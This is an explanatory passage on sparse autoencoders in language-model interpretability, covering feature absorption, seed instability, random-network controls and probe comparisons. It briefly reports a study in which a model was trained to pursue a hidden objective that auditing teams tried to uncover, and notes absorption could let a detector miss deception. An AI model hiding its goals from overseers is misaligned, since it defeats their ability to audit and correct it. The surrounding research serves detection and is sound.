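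Cunningham and colleagues took a method and its mathematics from vision science. They described their task as "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning", citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and did not argue from how the cortex works. In the later survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe sparse autoencoders as building on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. This history supports the claim that the algorithm can find sparse sums, but not that people can interpret the dictionary elements, which researchers had to test separately.

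Cunningham and colleagues used an automatic test that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023. The language model GPT-4 writes a description of an element based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict the element's activity on other texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Unlike word intrusion, this test requires a description and checks it on new inputs.

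They trained autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The descriptions and scores of the first five elements in one dictionary give an idea of the range:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
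| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

In the early layers, the learned elements scored much higher on average than single dimensions, random directions, principal components and ICA. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored only minimally higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought that sparse autoencoders might work less well in later layers, or that the test might underrate them there, because people can often best explain late elements by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

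They also tested whether the elements affect the model's behaviour. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on the same text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied the coefficients of some elements from that run into the run with "Bob", and measured how close the predictions came to those for "Vanessa". Getting equally close took fewer dictionary elements than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparseness itself seems to have helped. However, the sparser dictionaries rebuilt the activity less accurately, which limited how close the predictions could get.

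Removing a single element could also have the effect its description suggested. One element was active mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". But it was not active on all apostrophes. Cunningham and colleagues found other elements for those in words like "we'll" and "don't", so "apostrophe" is too broad a label for any one of them.

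In October 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger study, *Towards Monosemanticity: Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning*. Dictionary learning came from vision science and signal processing. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer and decomposed it into more than 4,000 elements, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the elements much easier to interpret than the neurons, and artificially activating an element changed the model's output as its description suggested. The evidence was more thorough than that of earlier studies, but it came from a far simpler network than the language models people use, so it was unclear whether the method would work as well on those.

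## Whether the sparse features of artificial networks are real and readable

The 2023 studies used small language models. By the end of 2024 researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on much larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list everything a model represents. For that to work, the model's activity has to be a sum of a few separate directions, the sparsest description has to pick out the directions that the model itself uses, and a person has to be able to read them. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and even if all of them hold, being able to read the directions might have no practical use.

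### Features that do not fit a single direction

An autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one number for its strength. Some of what language models represent does not fit this scheme. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), GPT-2 and Mistral 7B have circular representations of the days of the week and months of the year. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and neither means much without the other.

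A circle is useful for arithmetic that wraps around, such as adding days of the week. If Monday is at 0° and each day is about 51° (360/7) further round, adding two days means turning by about 103°. Saturday is at about 257°, so two days later is 360°, which is Monday again. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both use circles like this for such sums.

A sparse dictionary can still describe the days, with one element for each. A person could read all seven elements, but they leave out the order of the days, which the model uses when it adds. The circles also represent time as continuous, and a dictionary has to divide a continuous range into steps, as it does with the orientations of edges.

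Autoencoders usually also contain some "dense" units, which respond to a large share of all words, and many researchers suspected that these were accidents of training. In 2025 Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues examined them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Many of the units came in pairs with opposite directions, each pair representing one quantity that could be positive or negative. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity and trained a new autoencoder, it developed far fewer dense units, which suggests that the directions belong to the model. Some of the units tracked position in the text, and because every word has a position, a single unit for position cannot be inactive most of the time.

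A good sparse description is also weak evidence that the model has arranged its activity sparsely. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared word vectors with random vectors of the same mean and variance. At the same accuracy, autoencoders described the word vectors more sparsely than the random ones, but the difference was smaller than for artificial data made by summing a few directions. Passing the word vectors through a small, untrained network with random weights made them easier to describe sparsely.

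### Absorption

Even when the activity is a sparse sum, the sparsity penalty can favor the wrong sum, as it did with beards and faces. Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions **a** and **d**, each of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog produces the activity **a** + **d**. A text about a less common animal, such as a tapir, produces only **a**. Here are two dictionaries that rebuild the activity for both texts exactly.

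| | Elements **a** and **d** | Elements **a** and (**a** + **d**)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir text | 1 × **a** | 1 × **a** |
| Dog text | 1 × **a** + 1 × **d** | 1.41 × joint element |
| Active units for the dog text | 2 | 1 |
| L1 for the dog text | 2 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with the joint element gives a sparser code on both measures, and an autoencoder can produce that code in one pass. If the "animal" unit detects the direction **a** − **d**, its input is 1 for the tapir and 0 for the dog, so it is inactive for every dog. Somebody who looked at the texts that activate it would see tapirs, camels and otters, and would reasonably label it "animal".

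Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that when autoencoders are trained on real language models, the unit for a common feature can fail to respond when a rarer, related feature is present. They named this feature absorption. They first tested four artificial features in a space of 50 dimensions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four units recovered all of them. When one of the rare features appeared only together with the common one, still in 5% of inputs, the common feature's unit stopped responding whenever that rare feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

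The researchers tested real models on spelling because the right answer is always known. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for the first letters of words and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, fitted to labelled examples of the model's activity. One autoencoder had a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most words that begin with S, but it did not respond to "short", which activated a unit for that specific word instead.

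The element for "short" overlapped with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as much as the main unit's element did. But it was about five times as active, so it added about the same amount of "S" to the model's activity. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect if the researchers had already removed the S direction from the element. So the unit for "short", instead of the main unit, carried the information that the word starts with S.

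Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts a case only if the main units are completely inactive and one other unit clearly replaces them, so it probably misses some. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several units replace the main ones. Absorption matters most when a unit is used to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because it could miss a particular kind of deception that has its own unit.

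### Settings that produce the wrong elements

Researchers have to choose how many units of a sparse autoencoder should be active for each word. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the letter units of very sparse autoencoders were usually right when they responded but missed many words. With more active units, they missed fewer words but responded to more wrong ones. The best results came with about 25 to 50 active units in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that there is a correct number of active units and that most commonly used autoencoders have fewer.

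If too few elements may be active at once, even a dictionary of the right size can mix features. Suppose F and G are two directions at right angles, and inputs with F alone, G alone and both together are equally common. A dictionary containing just F and G can rebuild every input if both elements may be active at once. If only one may be active, the dictionary with the smallest squared error contains F and an element tilted about 32° from G towards F. The tilt increases the error for inputs with G alone but reduces it by more for inputs with both.

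In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) found that the number of active units also considerably changes the form of the patterns that ordinary autoencoders learn from images, such as how localized they are.

Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover the true features even with the correct settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active units. When all the directions were equally common, the Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they explained about 67%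 of the variance.

The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real text. All four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild its input fairly well while missing most of the features, including rare ones that a person might care about most.

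Whitening the data can also affect which features a sparse model finds. Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs in 1996, but most people who train autoencoders on language models don't whiten their data. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) simulated two sparse causes mixed into correlated data. The sparsest of all possible pairs of detecting directions missed the true causes before whitening and matched them afterwards. On two language models, whitening raised the accuracy with which a single unit could classify texts from 0.757 to 0.812 for autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but lowered the variance they explained from 81% to 77%. The autoencoder that reconstructs the activity best therefore does not always have the most useful units.

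### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

If a dictionary lists a model's real features, a larger dictionary should contain the smaller one plus whatever it missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 units. They moved units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some units added new information. For example, the 1,536-unit dictionary had a unit for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-unit dictionary had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

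Other units in the larger dictionaries were combinations of units from the smaller ones, just as an eight-element dictionary gave each toy object its own unit. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 elements of a large dictionary. It represented each element as a sum of about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The element for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E.

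To check these descriptions, they gave GPT-4o-mini the simpler elements that make up an element of the large dictionary and asked it to pick that element out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the simpler elements explained only 55% of the variance of the large dictionary's elements, which means many of those elements are more than combinations of simpler ones.

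The units an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this seed. They matched units between the two runs by their detecting weights and again by their rebuilding weights, and counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 units for Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared units had good descriptions, so any single run misses readable units.

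Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than Top-K ones did. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2 using autoencoders with an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active units reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, and found that a unit from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. Most units recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable units did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Word fragments appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable units and 11% of those of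 stable units.

Together, the unstable units covered nearly the same space in every run, so they were not pure noise, although their individual directions differed. This is possible because any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it. There may be no single best pair, for example when the weekdays are arranged in a circle. This argument defends the units that contribute most, but it also means that anyone who names an unstable unit is naming one arbitrary way of dividing up a space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that similar behaviour does not guarantee that two autoencoders have the same features.

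### One pass or several

Some of these failures could come from the autoencoder's encoder, which calculates all coefficients at once, whereas the units of the 1996 model inhibited one another until they settled. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit. It picks the element that best matches the input, subtracts that element's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

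In the earlier example with two overlapping elements, where the input equalled **f**₂, the method picks **f**₂ first. Subtracting it leaves nothing, so **f**₁ stays inactive without a high threshold.

Costa and colleagues compared this stepwise autoencoder with four one-pass autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. With ten active elements per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary contained more elements that resembled one another, which one-pass encoders have trouble telling apart, but the elements it chose for any one image were less alike. The images were small, and the researchers did not test whether people found the elements more readable.

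An encoder that optimizes the objective more accurately would not stop absorption, because the objective itself favors it. For the dog text **a** + **d**, the elements **a** and (**a** + **d**)/√2 have inner products of 1 and 1.41 with the input. Matching pursuit therefore picks the joint element, which reconstructs the input exactly, and leaves the "animal" element inactive.

### Readable units from random networks

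Most claims that units are readable rest on automatic scores like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers in several ways, and trained Top-K autoencoders on each version. For 100 units from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the unit and then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated that unit.

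The scores for trained and random models were often similar, though the gap was clearer in the small models than in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits this pattern. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. The scores fell to near chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

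A random network can have readable units because text is already sparse. Only one word out of tens of thousands occurs at each position, and a random network still treats the same word in a similar way each time. Multiplying by a random matrix W also preserves sums:

$$W\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf d_i=\sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf d_i)$$

If the input is a sum of a few directions **d**ᵢ with coefficients zᵢ, the output is a sum of new directions with the same coefficients. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a person can label one of them "the word lion". The label is accurate, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned.

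A different measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each unit, Heap and colleagues calculated the variety of the words that activated it most strongly. In trained models this variety increased in later layers, as expected if the units became more abstract. In random models most units continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score is a poor test, but they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

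Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each element started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction. They compared this with normal training on Gemma 2 2B. The description test measured how accurately a language model could use a unit's description to tell which of 100 texts activated the unit. Chance accuracy was 50%.

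| Test | Normal training | Elements kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description test | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the restriction leaves each element considerable room to learn. An element with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction **r** can be any vector 0.8**r** + 0.6**s**, where **s** is a unit vector perpendicular to **r**. It can therefore have an overlap of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The detecting weights were also trained without this restriction.

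Versions with fixed parts did worse. With fixed random elements, the variance explained fell to 58% and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. With fixed random detectors, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 on the description test. However, fixed random elements still equalled normal training at classifying texts with one unit, and both scored 0.70 in one comparison. Among more than 70,000 units, one will often match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

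### Vision models and human judges

Researchers who train autoencoders on vision models often check only the reconstruction error, the sparseness and how much the elements overlap. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measures indicate readability. They adapted the automatic score that Cunningham and colleagues had used for text by dividing each image into a grid and having a model caption every patch. A language model could then use the captions alone to describe a unit and predict its activity on ten other images.

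The researchers validated this score in a survey of human users, a step many vision studies omit. They compared it with the usual measures on bird photographs and two sets of everyday objects, using three vision models. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another, so a sparser or less overlapping dictionary was not necessarily more readable. The method's weakness is that it tests only concepts mentioned in the captions, so a unit for a texture that is hard to describe would score badly.

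Whether people can read a unit also depends on which concepts they have words for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a unit always form a concept, and the unit seems to have several meanings only if no human concept matches that set.

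Zhang and colleagues also prove which concepts a single unit can pick out. A standard autoencoder unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates everything in the concept from everything else. If the days of the week lie on a circle, one unit can pick out Saturday and Sunday, because a straight line can separate them from the other days. No single unit can pick out Tuesday and Thursday, the days that begin with T, because Wednesday lies between them. Two units can do it together if one is active for Tuesday to Thursday and the other for every day except Wednesday, but neither unit alone would have the label "begins with T". They conclude that splitting units more finely helps with some concepts but cannot separate every one, especially when one concept is part of another.

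### Whether readable units are useful

Researchers can use readable units to detect something in a model's activity, such as a false statement or a harmful request. The usual tool is a linear probe. A probe that uses units from a sparse dictionary might work better when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because choosing among a few meaningful units gives it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

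Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder units did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset, adding these probes to the ordinary methods they could choose from did not consistently improve results. The autoencoders also seemed to help find faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data, but simple methods without them did about as well.

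In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a similar result. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that did not appear in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe on a single autoencoder unit could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 units worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction was also worse than one on the original activity, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team gave this research a lower priority but still regarded autoencoders as one useful tool.

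Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at changing what a model does. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that altered the model's activity, including sparse autoencoders.

Comparing a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe is fair if one already knows which concept to look for. It would be surprising if the autoencoder did better, though, because the probe can use any direction and is fitted to that exact concept. The autoencoder learns without labels, and may have split the concept among many units or absorbed part of it into another unit.

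### Discovery, nested dictionaries and sparse weights

Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that one should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and other methods to act on known ones. Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of. In related work, the same group trained autoencoders on texts such as headlines, found the units that best predicted an outcome such as the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. One description was that a headline mentions being surprised or shocked. People can then test whether this predicts clicks without using the autoencoder, so it matters less that another run might have produced different descriptions.

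An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 also supports this use. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. But those teams could also search the model's training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, might reduce absorption more directly. The first few units have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the "animal" unit is in the smallest group and a unit for dogs is only in the largest. For the dog text **a** + **d**, the small group has a squared error of 1 if "animal" is active and 2 if it is silent. Training therefore penalizes absorption,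 which the ordinary objective does not. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and better results on several tests, with slightly worse reconstruction. But Matryoshka autoencoders were also among the three kinds that recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Those directions had no hierarchy, so the nested groups could do little to help.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, instead of training a dictionary on a finished model. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything that a given task did not need and examined what was left. For comparable performance, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

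One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had one neuron that responded to any quotation mark and another that distinguished single from double marks. A later part of the network used the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can read both these units and how the network uses them, which an autoencoder's dictionary alone does not allow. However, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

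By late 2026 few researchers on either side still claimed that an autoencoder lists a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the model. The comparisons with probes matter most for the pragmatic goal, while absorption and the dependence on seeds are more serious for the ambitious one, because a complete account cannot depend on the random numbers that training started from.

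It is still unclear whether a model has one correct set of features, partly because nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary model. Weight-sparse models could provide a known answer to test against. Researchers could take a weight-sparse model with neurons they already understand, such as the two for quotation marks, mix the neurons' activity together with a random rotation, and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. If the autoencoder's dictionary contained the original neurons whatever its size and random seed, that would be good evidence that sparse coding can recover a network's own variables.
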